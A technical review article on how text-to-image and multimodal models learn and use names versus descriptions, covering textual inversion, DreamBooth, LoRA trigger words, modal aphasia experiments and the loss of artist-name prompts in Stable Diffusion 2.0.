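Even with the right vector, a low score might not mean that the model lacks the knowledge. T5 and Qwen did not learn to give a name and its description similar embeddings, and an image network doesn't need them to, because it receives a whole sequence of vectors and learns which features matter. "Taj Mahal" and "a white marble tomb with a large dome and four towers" could have very different embeddings and still lead to similar buildings. RoBERTa's low score supports this reading, since RoBERTa comes from the same family of language models as SimCSE but lacks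 the further training on similarity.

High scores are also hard to interpret, because many names contain a clue. An encoder can match a description of a palace with a name containing "Palazzo" without knowing anything about the particular building. GPT-5 also deliberately made the descriptions ambiguous, so some might fit several landmarks.

The smaller CLIP encoder gave the most informative result. If the test was sound for this encoder, the right name was the closest match for about one in five landmark descriptions and among the closest 100 for three in four. A description may therefore produce an embedding near that of the right name but not closest to it. The image would then often show the right kind of building but not the building itself.

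A better test would be to train a small classifier to identify the landmark from the full sequence of embeddings, or to compare the pictures that the name and the description produce. Either would measure information that the image network could use, even if the name's embeddings are far from the description's.

### Adding a description to a name

Ozaki and colleagues also tested whether a description helps when the prompt already contains the name. They generated pictures of the same landmarks and paintings from four main kinds of prompt: the original caption alone, and the caption followed by either the full Wikipedia introductions for the things it mentioned, a summary of them, or a shorter summary. Language models wrote the summaries. For the shorter one, called TextTIGER, the researchers gave the model an explicit token count.

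One of their measures, DINOScore, compares the generated picture with a reference image of the landmark. The table gives the results for landmarks when Qwen3 wrote the summaries:

| Image model | Caption only | With full introductions (about 733 tokens) | With a summary (about 190 tokens) | With a shorter summary (about 75 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamlike 2.0 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 33.2 | 45.2 |
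| PixArt-α | 19.0 | 34.8 | 34.9 | 45.9 |
| FLUX | 30.0 | 37.4 | 39.9 | 49.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 36.5 | 35.2 | 39.5 | 52.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 40.4 | 20.2 | 41.5 | 54.7 |

The shorter summary gave the best result for every model. For example, when Stable Diffusion 3.5 was given only the caption for Po-i-Kalyan, a group of religious buildings in Uzbekistan, it drew something unlike the real place, but with the summary it drew the right kinds of domes and minarets. Vision-language models also scored the images made with summaries higher, typically by about one point on a five-point scale. The study had no human judges.

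The full introductions lowered the DINOScore for three of the models and raised it for PixArt-α and FLUX, though those two did worse on a measure of human preference. Ozaki and colleagues attribute the worse results to the encoders' length limits. That could explain Dreamlike's result, since its CLIP encoder accepts only 77 tokens, but not that of Qwen-Image, which accepts 4,096 and had the largest drop. Another likely reason is that encyclopedia introductions contain dates, places and history, which give little information about how a building looks.

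Shorter summaries were not always better either. For paintings, FLUX's DINOScore was 36.9 with the longer summary and 33.8 with the shorter one. A summary's content probably matters as well as its length, but the experiment changed both at once.

It is also unclear how detailed the description has to be. For "Giant's Castle", adding that it is a mountain would correct the biggest mistake. Ozaki and colleagues did not report results for the description without the name, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the name still contributed once the description was added.

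They did check whether descriptions helped more with unfamiliar names. When an encoder had failed the matching test for a landmark or painting, adding the summary usually improved the picture. When it had passed, the summary helped less and sometimes made the picture slightly worse. This pattern is plausible and fits the results of Hoag and colleagues, who found no benefit from adding descriptions to the names of well-known characters and celebrities.

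However, the flawed matching test determined which names counted as familiar. FLUX's T5 encoder ranked the right landmark first only 0.5% of the time, or for about 14 landmarks, and its CLIP encoder almost never did. An average over so few landmarks could easily be negative by chance. So the evidence that a short description helps with obscure names is much stronger than the evidence that it harms familiar ones.

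### Making new faces from the embeddings of names

The studies discussed so far start with words and examine the pictures they produce. In *MagicNaming*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead started with a photograph of a face and predicted a name's embedding from it.

Zhao and colleagues collected about 810,000 pictures of 42,000 celebrities from LAION and ran each celebrity's name through the text encoders of Stable Diffusion XL. They kept the first eight vectors of the output, each with 2,048 numbers, and trained a network to predict those vectors from a picture of the celebrity. Given a photograph of someone else, the network produces the embedding of a name that doesn't exist. The researchers insert this embedding before that of the prompt's first word and leave the image model unchanged.

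This works because the embedding of a celebrity's name depends little on the rest of the prompt. In the paper's examples, moving the embedding to a different prompt kept the same person in a new scene, and changing the embedding gave a new person in the same scene.

To strengthen the likeness, Zhao and colleagues compare each predicted embedding *F* with the average embedding of all 42,000 names and exaggerate the difference:

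$$F' = F_{\text{mean}} + \delta\,(F - F_{\text{mean}})$$

They set *δ* to 5 and then rescaled the result to a fixed length. The formula resembles classifier-free guidance. The average contains what the embeddings of celebrities' names have in common, so subtracting it from one name's embedding should leave mostly what distinguishes that person from the others.

Zhao and colleagues also mixed the embeddings of two people in different proportions. This produced fictional people who looked consistent from one picture to the next and whose appearance changed gradually with the proportions. Celebrity names therefore seem to occupy a continuous region of the embedding space, in which points between the names also produce usable faces. Zhao and colleagues make the stronger claim that every point in the region corresponds to a person, but a few examples can't establish that.

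The likenesses of real people were imperfect. Zhao and colleagues tested 20 people whose names did not produce a consistent face in Stable Diffusion XL. The average face similarity between pairs of generated images rose from 0.34 with the person's name to 0.56 with the predicted embedding. This number is hard to interpret because the researchers report choosing the pairs at random from all 1,000 images in a test, and many pairs would show different people. In a separate test, similarity to the original photograph was only 0.40, rising to between 0.45 and 0.50 when the researchers also trained the image network.

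Even an approximate likeness shows that an image network can draw more faces than it has learned names for. If a person's name doesn't produce their face, the network may still draw a similar one from a different embedding, as it can when researchers learn an embedding for a new word from a few pictures. But a 60-word description contains far less detail about a face than a photograph does, so it might not lead to the same embedding.

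## Experiments that teach a model a new name

The most direct way to find out what links a word to a picture is to teach a model the link. Researchers invent a word, choose the pictures that go with it and train a model on both, so they know where the word's meaning came from. The studies so far mostly examined models that had learned their words from billions of web captions, and nobody can be sure which of those captions mattered. Experiments with invented words therefore provide the strongest evidence on cause.

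The experiments show that a few pictures, without any description, are enough to teach a model a new name. They also show that a model can draw what a name refers to without being able to describe it. They are weaker evidence of how models learn names in ordinary training, because the model sees the same few pictures many times in a short period.

### Learning one new embedding

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced textual inversion, which teaches a model a word by finding one new starting vector and changing nothing else. They began with three to five pictures of an object and added a placeholder word, $S_*$, to the vocabulary. Its vector started as a copy of the vector for an ordinary word, such as "cat". They then put the placeholder into neutral captions, such as "A photo of $S_*$", and adjusted its vector to reduce the same error that the model's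 original training had reduced:

$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_v(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

The symbols mean the same as in the original training objective, except that *τ*<sub>v</sub>(*y*) is the encoding of the caption when the placeholder has the vector *v*. The text encoder and the image network do not change. After 5,000 steps, or about two hours, the new word worked in prompts such as "an oil painting of $S_*$".

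The network did not change, so it must already have been able to draw something close to the object, as Zhao and colleagues found for new faces.

Gal and colleagues also compared the learned word with descriptions. They showed people four pictures of each object and asked for a description, of at most 12 or at most 30 words, that would let an artist recreate it. They used these descriptions in place of $S_*$. The learned word produced images that looked more like the object, both by CLIP similarity and in people's rankings. The descriptions usually captured an object's main features but missed details such as the colour pattern on a teapot, and a mug shaped like a skull was hard to describe.

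The descriptions also made it harder to change the scene. When "on the beach" was added to the prompt, the model was more likely to leave out the beach if the prompt used a description than if it used the learned word. Gal and colleagues suggest that a long description reduces the model's attention to the rest of the prompt.

The comparison favours the learned word, because training fitted its vector to the same pictures it had to match. A description longer than 30 words might also have done better. The model had presumably never learned these objects, so it could only assemble them from parts when given a description. The experiment therefore shows how imprecisely the model does this, but it does not test whether a description can bring up a character the model learned in training.

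Using two or three learned words instead of one gave likenesses that were about as good but made the object harder to place in new scenes. The single word often captured an object's general character better than its exact shape. CLIP similarity scores are not very sensitive to shape, so they probably make the likenesses look better than they were.

Mello, Calegario and Ramalho (2023), in *ELODIN*, give an example of why a description can't replace a name. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a middle-aged brunette woman with blue eyes and a thin nose, first at the beach and then at a business meeting. Every face fitted the description, but the two prompts produced different women even from the same starting noise. A description leaves most of a face unspecified, and the model fills in the rest differently each time.

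Their own method can make a name from a description, without any pictures of the concept. It starts with the embedding of a general word such as "bird", generates an image, measures how well the image matches "a yellow hawk", and adjusts the embedding to improve the match. Repeating the process with different noise gives a different hawk, but each finished embedding keeps producing the same hawk in new scenes. The evidence is mostly example pictures. If they are typical, one description corresponds to many possible names, each more specific than the description.

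### Tying a rare token to a few photographs

*DreamBooth* (2022) changes the model instead of searching for a new vector. Ruiz, Li and colleagues labelled three to five photographs of a subject with a caption such as "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare token. They then trained all the layers of the image model on these pictures for about 1,000 steps, which took around five minutes. *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that DreamBooth gives a new meaning to an existing token instead of adding one to the vocabulary.

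The token should be rare because the model would first have to unlearn the meaning of a common one. Ruiz and colleagues found that words like "unique" and "special" worked less well for this reason. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" has a similar problem, because the software may split it into single letters, which the model already associates with other things. Fraser's made-up words produced consistent pictures without any teaching, which also suggests that unfamiliar strings can have existing associations. Ruiz and colleagues therefore picked short, rare tokens from the text encoder's vocabulary.

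*Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022) made the choice more systematic by counting how often each token occurred in 200,000 LAION captions and picking one that occurred about five to ten times. Many people instead used "sks", the token in the earliest public version of DreamBooth for Stable Diffusion. *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) dropped "sks" because it brought unwanted meaning into the pictures. SKS is also the name of a Soviet rifle. A rare token can still have a strong association if most of the few captions that contain it are paired with the same kind of picture.

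A model learns a new name better when the caption pairs the rare token with the correct ordinary noun. Ruiz and colleagues tested this with five subjects and measured how similar the generated subject was to the real one. The score was 0.74 when they trained the model with the correct noun, 0.45 with a wrong noun and 0.30 with no noun. When they called a backpack a "can", some of the generated backpacks were cylindrical. The new name seems to work by adding details to a general category that the model has already learned.

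The training can also damage the model's use of the general word. If every picture captioned "a [V] dog" shows the same dog, the model may start to draw that dog for "a dog" too. Ruiz and colleagues call this language drift. To prevent it, they had the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of "a dog" and mixed them into the training images. This lowered the similarity between pictures of ordinary members of the category and pictures of the specific subject from 0.66 to 0.49.

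Language drift may be a small version of how an ordinary word, such as "plumber", comes to produce a specific character in released models.

DreamBooth gives a closer likeness than textual inversion because it can change the whole network. Ruiz and colleagues applied both to Stable Diffusion and asked 72 people which result better matched the real subject. People chose DreamBooth in 68% of the comparisons and textual inversion in 22%. The researchers also gave Imagen a careful description of a yellow alarm clock, including the position of the yellow "3" on its face. Imagen drew a different clock, while the model that had learned a name for the clock reproduced it closely.

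### LoRA trigger words and current practice

Both methods date from 2022, and few people now use them in their original form. Training a whole model for each subject takes a lot of computing power and storage. Most people who teach an image model a new concept today use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

*W* is one of the model's weight matrices, and *B* and *A* are two much thinner matrices. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, but with a rank of 16, *B* and *A* contain only 32,000 between them. The user can share *B* and *A* as a small file, which other people can add to their own copies of the model. DreamBooth is still used with LoRA, as in *Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (2025), which uses several tokens for each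 character.

| Method | What the training changes | Word in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | One starting vector | A new placeholder word |
| DreamBooth | The whole image network, and often the text encoder | A rare existing token and an ordinary noun |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to the original weights | A trigger word |
| Newer methods that use a reference picture | Nothing for the individual subject | Often no special word |

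The instructions for writing LoRA captions fit the idea that names work through exclusive association. Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, advises FLUX.2 users to put the trigger word in every caption and describe everything visible except the concept they want to teach. If the captions for pictures of a character mention the garden and the sunny day, the model can connect the background with those words, which leaves only the trigger word to connect with the character. If the captions also mentioned the character's red cap, the model might connect the cap partly with "red cap" instead of the trigger word.

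A common trigger word is "ohwx". AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends it because it doesn't conflict with what the model has already learned. The older trigger word "sks" is also still in use. For example, *trained-flux2-klein-4b*, a FLUX.2 LoRA published by mariosesan, responds to "a photo of sks dog".

For many purposes, people no longer need to teach the model a word, because they can give it a picture instead. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a shift towards methods such as PhotoMaker and InstantID, which take a picture of a person as input and need no training for each new person. In *VLMs Need Words*, a 2026 study of vision-language models, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues gave Google's Nano Banana 2 a single photograph of each person and got four new pictures of that person in different poses and lighting.

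### How many learned words a picture needs

One learned word is often enough to generate a recognisable object, but reproducing a particular picture may take several. In *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Haviv, Sarfaty and colleagues (2024) propose measuring how familiar a picture is to a model by the number of learned words needed to reproduce it. If the picture's contents appeared often in the training data, one word should be enough.

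To test this, they trained a model from scratch on pictures of simple shapes, so that they knew how often each combination had appeared. They then applied textual inversion with one to five tokens to 20 pictures from each of three groups and recorded the smallest number that worked:

| Contents of the picture | Tokens usually needed |
|---|---|
| Common in the training data | 1 |
| Rare in the training data | 2 to 3 |
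| Absent from the training data | 4 to 5 |

They also tried the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using photographs and artworks that people had sorted into common and original. A common picture of a house scored 0.31 with one token on a measure of visual difference, where lower is closer. An unusual one scored 0.71 with one token and needed five to reach 0.32. The score for an unusual picture of an animal improved to 0.33 with four tokens but worsened to 0.52 with five.

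These results are less convincing than those for the shapes, because people judged which pictures were common without counting how often similar ones appeared in the training data. An unusual picture may also need more tokens simply because it contains more detail. A low token count could mean that the model has learned this particular house, or only that the house looks like thousands of others.

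Still, because the method needs neither a name nor a description, it could in principle show that a model can easily draw a face even if no one knows which words would produce it.

Haviv and colleagues' shape models also provide some of the clearest evidence that descriptions can work. One model, trained only on blue squares and red circles, drew one of each when asked for a "blue circle". But when the training data covered up to 60 combinations of shape, colour, size and texture, with one combination left out, the model consistently drew the missing one from its description. A model can follow a description of something new if it was trained on the parts in enough different combinations.

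### Names that a model can draw but not describe

Someone who knows what Mario looks like can usually draw him, at least roughly, and describe him. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni and colleagues found that unified multimodal models, which produce both text and images, often have one of these abilities without the other.

In August 2025, Aerni and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to draw nine famous film posters from their titles. In separate conversations, they asked it to describe the same posters. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a checklist for each poster and marked the drawing and the description against it, and the researchers verified the results by hand. The drawings failed about 6% of the checks and the descriptions about 45%.

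For the second Harry Potter film, the drawn poster passed 16 of 17 checks in one round of marking. The description gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy, who are not on the poster. About three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented details rather than omissions. The drawn posters sometimes had a wrong detail but never an added character or object. Asking ChatGPT to visualise the poster before describing it didn't solve the problem.

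The checklists made the gap look wider than it was, because whenever ChatGPT invented something, the researchers added a requirement that it be absent. Nearly all the inventions came from the descriptions, so the drawn posters passed these extra checks easily. Without those checks, the gap is still large. The error rates from one round of marking are 35% for the descriptions (43 of 122 checks) and 5% for the drawings (6 of 122).

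Aerni and colleagues also chose posters that ChatGPT could reproduce well, and kept the most accurate drawing when it produced several. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and two versions of Grok couldn't reproduce any of the posters. The experiment therefore shows that a model can draw much better than it describes, but not how often this happens. OpenAI has not explained how GPT-5 produces images, so the drawing and the description may come from partly separate systems.

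To remove these uncertainties, Aerni and colleagues taught new names to two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They made portraits of 600 invented people, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessory options (including none). Each portrait came with a random name, such as "Halsey Welson", and no other information about the person. They trained only the language model at the centre of each system, so everything the system learned about these people had to be stored in it.

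Both models learned to draw the right features for each name. But when they answered multiple-choice questions about the same person's eye colour, hair or accessories, they were about a third as accurate as when drawing, and barely better than the 20% or so expected from guessing. They were no better at answering questions about the features they drew most accurately.

Harmon was poor at answering questions in general, so Aerni and colleagues gave it a simpler test in which the prompt described the person's features in German. Harmon did clearly better than guessing on this test. A general weakness with text therefore does not fully explain its trouble with the names.

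A model might pass the drawing test by memorising one picture per name. The final experiment checked for this with 840 pictures combining seven simple shapes, six colours, five patterns and four positions. Each property had its own made-up word; "leamasifer", for example, meant a triangle. The models trained on 80% of the combinations and then drew the rest.

The models drew most of the unseen combinations correctly, so they had learned what each word contributed to a picture. But they did poorly when asked what the words meant. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right position in about 97% of its pictures, but when asked which position a word meant, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. On shapes, it answered about 23% of the questions correctly, compared with 14% for guessing.

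These results show that a model can learn to draw something by name without gaining any usable description of it. This makes sense because the training rewarded the models for producing the right picture after a name, but never for describing the thing named.

### Whether the knowledge spreads to text

A year later, a larger experiment found almost the same thing. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, taught three models 350 facts about invented things, using 8,552 pictures. A caption might ask for "Arvenbrock's jersey", for example, and only the picture would show that its number was 10. They then tested whether each model could draw the fact and whether it could state it:

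| Model | Drew the fact correctly | Stated it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% |
| Random guessing | Not given | 16.0% |

SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of the numbers correctly and stated none of them. Li and colleagues conclude that some knowledge passes directly from pictures to text, but the evidence is weak. It is mainly SenseNova-U1's score of 68% on questions about size, where guessing would give 50%. That category had only 50 questions, and across 21 combinations of model and category, one score that high could easily be luck.

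Li and colleagues further trained the models on written questions and answers about half of the invented things and tested them on the other half. Average scores rose for BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 but fell for GLM-Omni, and all three models still scored zero on numbers and written text. Training examples in which the model drew a picture, commented on it and then answered the question helped more.

These experiments all added new names to finished models. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) tested whether a model trained from the start to both draw and answer questions would connect the two. It removed particular colours and shapes from one part of the original training. When a colour was missing from the drawing examples, the model couldn't draw it, even though it had learned to answer questions about it. The reverse was also true. Spatial relations, sizes and counts carried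 over better, but mostly from answering questions to drawing.

### From a description to a picture

None of these experiments used a description as the prompt. Aerni and colleagues' models produced pictures and text from names, but a user who describes a character needs the model to produce a picture from the description. Work on the reversal curse suggests that success in one direction is weak evidence of success in another.

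The 600 portraits would be a good way to test whether a description can call up a learned face without the name. Each combination of eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessory belongs to only one of the invented people, and the researchers chose that person's other features, such as face shape and skin tone, at random. One could give the trained model the four features without the name and check whether the other features match that person's. If they do, the description has retrieved the learned face. If they vary from picture to picture, the model has only combined the four features it was given.

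The closest existing experiment is by Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*. They taught models written profiles of invented characters and then asked for pictures that depended on those profiles. Most models failed, but did much better if they first reasoned in words.

They found the same pattern when the prompt itself contained all the necessary information. In one task, the prompt might state that the letter A represents the number 1 and that 1 represents a cat, then ask for the animal that A represents. In the simplest version, BAGEL solved none of the prompt pairs when it drew immediately and 75% when it reasoned in words first.

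This matters for descriptions that identify a thing without stating how it looks. Niu and colleagues mention a prompt for the flower that people commonly give on Mother's Day. If a model first writes "carnation", the image network can work from the name instead of the description. Systems that rewrite prompts before drawing may therefore succeed with such descriptions where the image network alone would fail.

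### Arbitrary names for shapes

Learning a name can also change how well a model tells things apart. To study this in vision-language models, Shahgir and colleagues showed the models a random squiggle and asked which of four squiggles in a second picture had the same shape. The models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

The researchers then taught each model names for ten squiggles, using exercises that never required it to compare two pictures. They tried three kinds of name:

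| Names taught | Qwen3VL-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names, such as "John" | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary nouns, such as "cup" | 86.0% | 50.5% |

Every kind of name helped, although none described the shapes. The models already had the necessary information. Before the models learned any names, a direct comparison of their internal vectors matched the squiggles correctly 74.2% of the time for Qwen and 91.7% for Gemma. After learning the names, Qwen could reason that the first squiggle was a "brick" and one of the four was also a "brick", so the two must match.

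To see what had changed inside the models, Shahgir and colleagues converted the vectors for each shape into the words they most resembled. They then measured how different the sets of words *A* and *B* for two shapes were:

$$D(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If one shape gives the words "star", "red" and "polygon" and another gives "legs", "red" and "polygon", they share two of the four distinct words, so the distance between them is 0.5. In Qwen, learning names raised the average distance between squiggles to about the same level as between familiar shapes such as circles and stars. The kinds of name that raised this distance most also improved accuracy most.

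This measure would rise almost automatically, since training taught the model to give different shapes different words. Direct comparison of Qwen's vectors also became more accurate at every layer, which is a better sign of real change.

A model can also learn to do this without a name. When Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen on the matching task itself, it matched 98.7% of new squiggles correctly, even though the squiggles' vectors were less distinct in terms of words than after Qwen had learned ordinary nouns. It also matched simple mazes, which it had not trained on, correctly 99% of the time.

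The table also shows that ordinary nouns worked best for Qwen and random strings for Gemma, so DreamBooth's preference for rare tokens isn't a general rule. One reason may be that these models only had to produce the name, so the old meaning of "cup" did little harm, whereas in an image model it could put a cup in the picture.

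## What changed when released models got new text encoders

Companies often change the text encoder, training pictures and captions together when they release a new image model, so it is hard to tell why a name stops working. Experiments with invented names avoid this problem because researchers control what changes. The best-known case of a name that stopped working is that of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy painter. Soon after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, users complained that adding his name to a prompt no longer gave them pictures in his style.

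Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion used OpenAI's CLIP as their text encoder. Version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which was developed with Stability AI's support by LAION, the group behind the LAION image collection. Willison (2022) blamed the new encoder when Rutkowski's name and many other old tricks stopped working in prompts. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave the same explanation, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," he wrote. He denied that the company had removed artists' work from the training data or restricted their names.

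### What else Stability AI changed

Stable Diffusion 2.0 differed from earlier versions in more than its encoder. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes a training set of LAION pictures that scored well for visual appeal, from which the company filtered out adult content. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", partly because it wrongly classified many harmless pictures as adult content. According to the release notes *Stable Diffusion 2 is here!*, the developers also trained the image network from scratch, though it had the same number of parameters as in version 1.5.

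Two weeks later, version 2.1 kept the new encoder but was trained further, on more data and with a looser filter. Stability AI said these changes brought back "many of the old prompts".

| Version | Text encoder | Training of the image network | What happened to names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.5 | OpenAI's CLIP | LAION pictures | Many artists' names worked, including Rutkowski's |
| 2.0 | OpenCLIP | From scratch, with a strict adult-content filter | Users reported that Rutkowski's name and others had stopped working |
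| 2.1 | OpenCLIP | Version 2.0 trained further, with a looser filter | Many old prompts worked again, but not Rutkowski's name |

Version 2.1 kept the same encoder as 2.0, so the encoder alone can't explain why a prompt failed in 2.0 if it worked in 2.1. Stability AI did not list the prompts that improved, however, and some may have improved only because the new model drew people better in general.

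The last column relies partly on measurements by Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*. They trained a network to turn a picture's style into an embedding, averaged the embeddings of each artist's real paintings, and compared the average with pictures generated from the artist's name. The similarity scores for Stable Diffusion 2.1 varied widely across 96 artists. Georges Seurat and Leonid Afremov scored high, while Rutkowski and the Chinese artist Ruan Jia scored low. Version 1.4 had captured both Rutkowski's and Ruan Jia's styles.

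Somepalli and colleagues suspect that Stability AI removed the missing artists from the training data or made the model forget them. For Rutkowski, they cite a report that the company had excluded his work, which contradicts Mostaque. Their measurements can't show whether an artist's pictures were in the training data. Every prompt contained the artist's name, so a low score shows only that the name did not produce the style.

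Dehouche and Dehouche (2023), in *What's in a Text-to-Image Prompt?*, view version 2.1 more favourably. They present it as able to reproduce the styles of living artists, and show pictures made with the names of the photographer Brandon Stanton and the illustrator Magali Villeneuve. But they show only a few examples, and none made from the same prompts without the names. A prompt that already specifies a "digital illustration" with "Victorian aesthetics" might give much the same picture without Villeneuve's name.

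### Whether the style stayed in the model

Mostaque's explanation is incomplete. The image network in the first versions of Stable Diffusion also learned from LAION pictures, so anything it could draw in Rutkowski's style came from LAION, whatever OpenAI's data contained. LAION also includes many artists. Somepalli and colleagues found 3,840 different style terms, many of them artists' names, in the captions of 12 million of its most attractive pictures.

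The encoder could still have made the difference. If OpenAI's training data contained many of Rutkowski's paintings with his name in the caption, CLIP would have learned to give "Greg Rutkowski" an embedding close to those of similar painters and of phrases like "epic fantasy art". An image network that had learned to draw fantasy art from other captions could then respond to his name even if few of its own training images were labelled with it. If the name was rare in OpenCLIP's training data, its embedding would be less distinctive, and the image network would have had to learn the connection between the name and the style almost from scratch.

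On this account, version 2.0 might well have been able to draw something like Rutkowski's style from other words, but none of the evidence above tests this. The image network was new, so it could not have kept the style from version 1.5 and would have had to learn it again from the filtered pictures.

Textual inversion on a few of Rutkowski's paintings would be a good test of whether version 2.0 could already draw his style, because it leaves the network unchanged. If the learned word gave his style in new scenes, only the name was missing. Mostaque's advice, to train the model further on the missing artists, would restore the style but wouldn't test this, because the training could also teach the network something new.

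### How often users named artists

Users complained so much about losing one painter's name because they had come to depend on artists' names. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) collected 1.8 million different prompts that people had typed into the first version of Stable Diffusion on a public chat server. "Greg Rutkowski" was one of the common phrases, along with "highly detailed" and "intricate". *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) found the word "by" in 943,503 of about 2.2 million prompts in the same collection, or 43%. Many of these prompts probably used it in phrases such as "by Greg Rutkowski", though "by" has other uses.

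In *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (2024), McCormack, Llano and colleagues counted people's names in DiffusionDB and two sets of Midjourney prompts. *Civiverse* (2024) gives later figures for users of open models.

| Prompts | Period | Most-named artist | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDB | August 2022 | Greg Rutkowski | 9.6% of prompts that mention a name |
| Midjourney | Summer 2022 | Craig Mullins | 4.1% of prompts that mention a name |
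| Midjourney | October and November 2023 | Wes Anderson | 0.5% of prompts that mention a name |
| Civiverse | September 2023 to April 2024 | Usually Greg Rutkowski | His name: 0.5% to 1.1% of all prompts |

Dehouche and Dehouche found a far higher share, with Rutkowski's name in 41% of 72,980 prompts from Lexica, a search engine for Stable Diffusion pictures. Lexica featured selected pictures, and its users can copy prompts they like, so the figure reflects fashion more than ordinary use.

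Artists' names in general remained common in prompts for longer than Rutkowski's did. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a random sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts, 25.5% named at least one artist and 10.8% named several.

Popular names aren't necessarily effective. Wang, Montoya and colleagues repeat a comparison of prompt writers to wizards who add a word to their spell book because it once seemed to work. People also used artists' names for reasons other than imitation. McCormack and colleagues note that early guides to Stable Diffusion recommended phrases such as "trending on artstation", which refers to a website where professional artists show their work, and that early versions needed such phrases to produce good pictures. Rutkowski's name probably served partly as another way to ask for a polished painting.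 By late 2023, "trending on artstation" was no longer among the ten most common phrases on Midjourney, and the average prompt was shorter.

Dehouche and Dehouche suggest that names from this website worked so well because the site encouraged artists to label their pictures in detail for people with disabilities. The labels also made the pictures unusually good training material. A painter who wrote careful labels would have given the model many clean examples of the name paired with the style.

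### Artist names in later models

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 added a T5 encoder alongside CLIP, and artists' names seem to have lost some of their effect again. Su and colleagues left Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX out of a test of whether software can identify which artist a prompt named, because the names often had little or no effect on the style, even in simple prompts. They suggest, but did not test, that the developers filtered the training data and that the models might still produce the styles from a description.

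They did measure the effect of names in three older open models. For each prompt, they generated one picture with an artist's name and one without, from the same starting noise, and calculated the CLIP similarity between the two. A lower similarity means the name changed the picture more.

| Image model | Text encoder | Simple prompts | Long prompts from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 0.520 | 0.643 |
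| Stable Diffusion XL | Two CLIP encoders | 0.571 | 0.738 |
| PixArt-Σ | T5 | 0.632 | 0.816 |

Names had the smallest effect in PixArt-Σ, which uses only T5 and is the only one of the three models without CLIP. Its pictures were also the least similar to the artists' real work. Yet DeepFloyd IF, which also uses only T5, produced more of He and colleagues' 50 characters by name than any other open image model they tested. A T5 encoder therefore doesn't prevent names from working if the image network has learned to use the encoder's embeddings.

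In every model, the artist's name affected the picture less when the prompt was long. Each additional name also changed the picture less than the one before. A long description can therefore weaken a name's effect, at least when the name refers to a style and the other words suggest a different one.

At least four things could explain why names have a weak effect in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX: the filtering, captions rewritten without the names, the new combination of encoders, or later training towards pictures that people prefer. Researchers could begin to separate these possible causes by training the same image network four times, once for each combination of old or new encoders and old or new captions, and counting which names work in each version. Even a small experiment of this kind would give better evidence than comparing two commercial releases.

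The disappearance of artists' names also shows that the gap between names and descriptions can close either because descriptions work better or because names work worse.

### Language models as text encoders

FLUX.2-klein, which Black Forest Labs released in January 2026, takes its embeddings from the language model Qwen3-8B. Qwen-Image-2.1, released in September 2026, uses the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. These encoders were trained on a great deal of text about the world, so one might expect them to identify a panda or a famous building from a description and pass that information to the image generator.

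Recent results suggest that this mostly doesn't happen by itself. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) tested five image models on prompts whose content the model has to infer, such as an idiom, the consequence of an event or an object described only by its use. One test was WISE, a set of 1,000 prompts that require knowledge of the world. Qwen-Image-2.1 scored 49.0 and FLUX.2-klein 49.6. The older Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-schnell, which use T5 and CLIP, encoders that capture much less world knowledge, scored only a few points lower, at 47.0 and 46.0.

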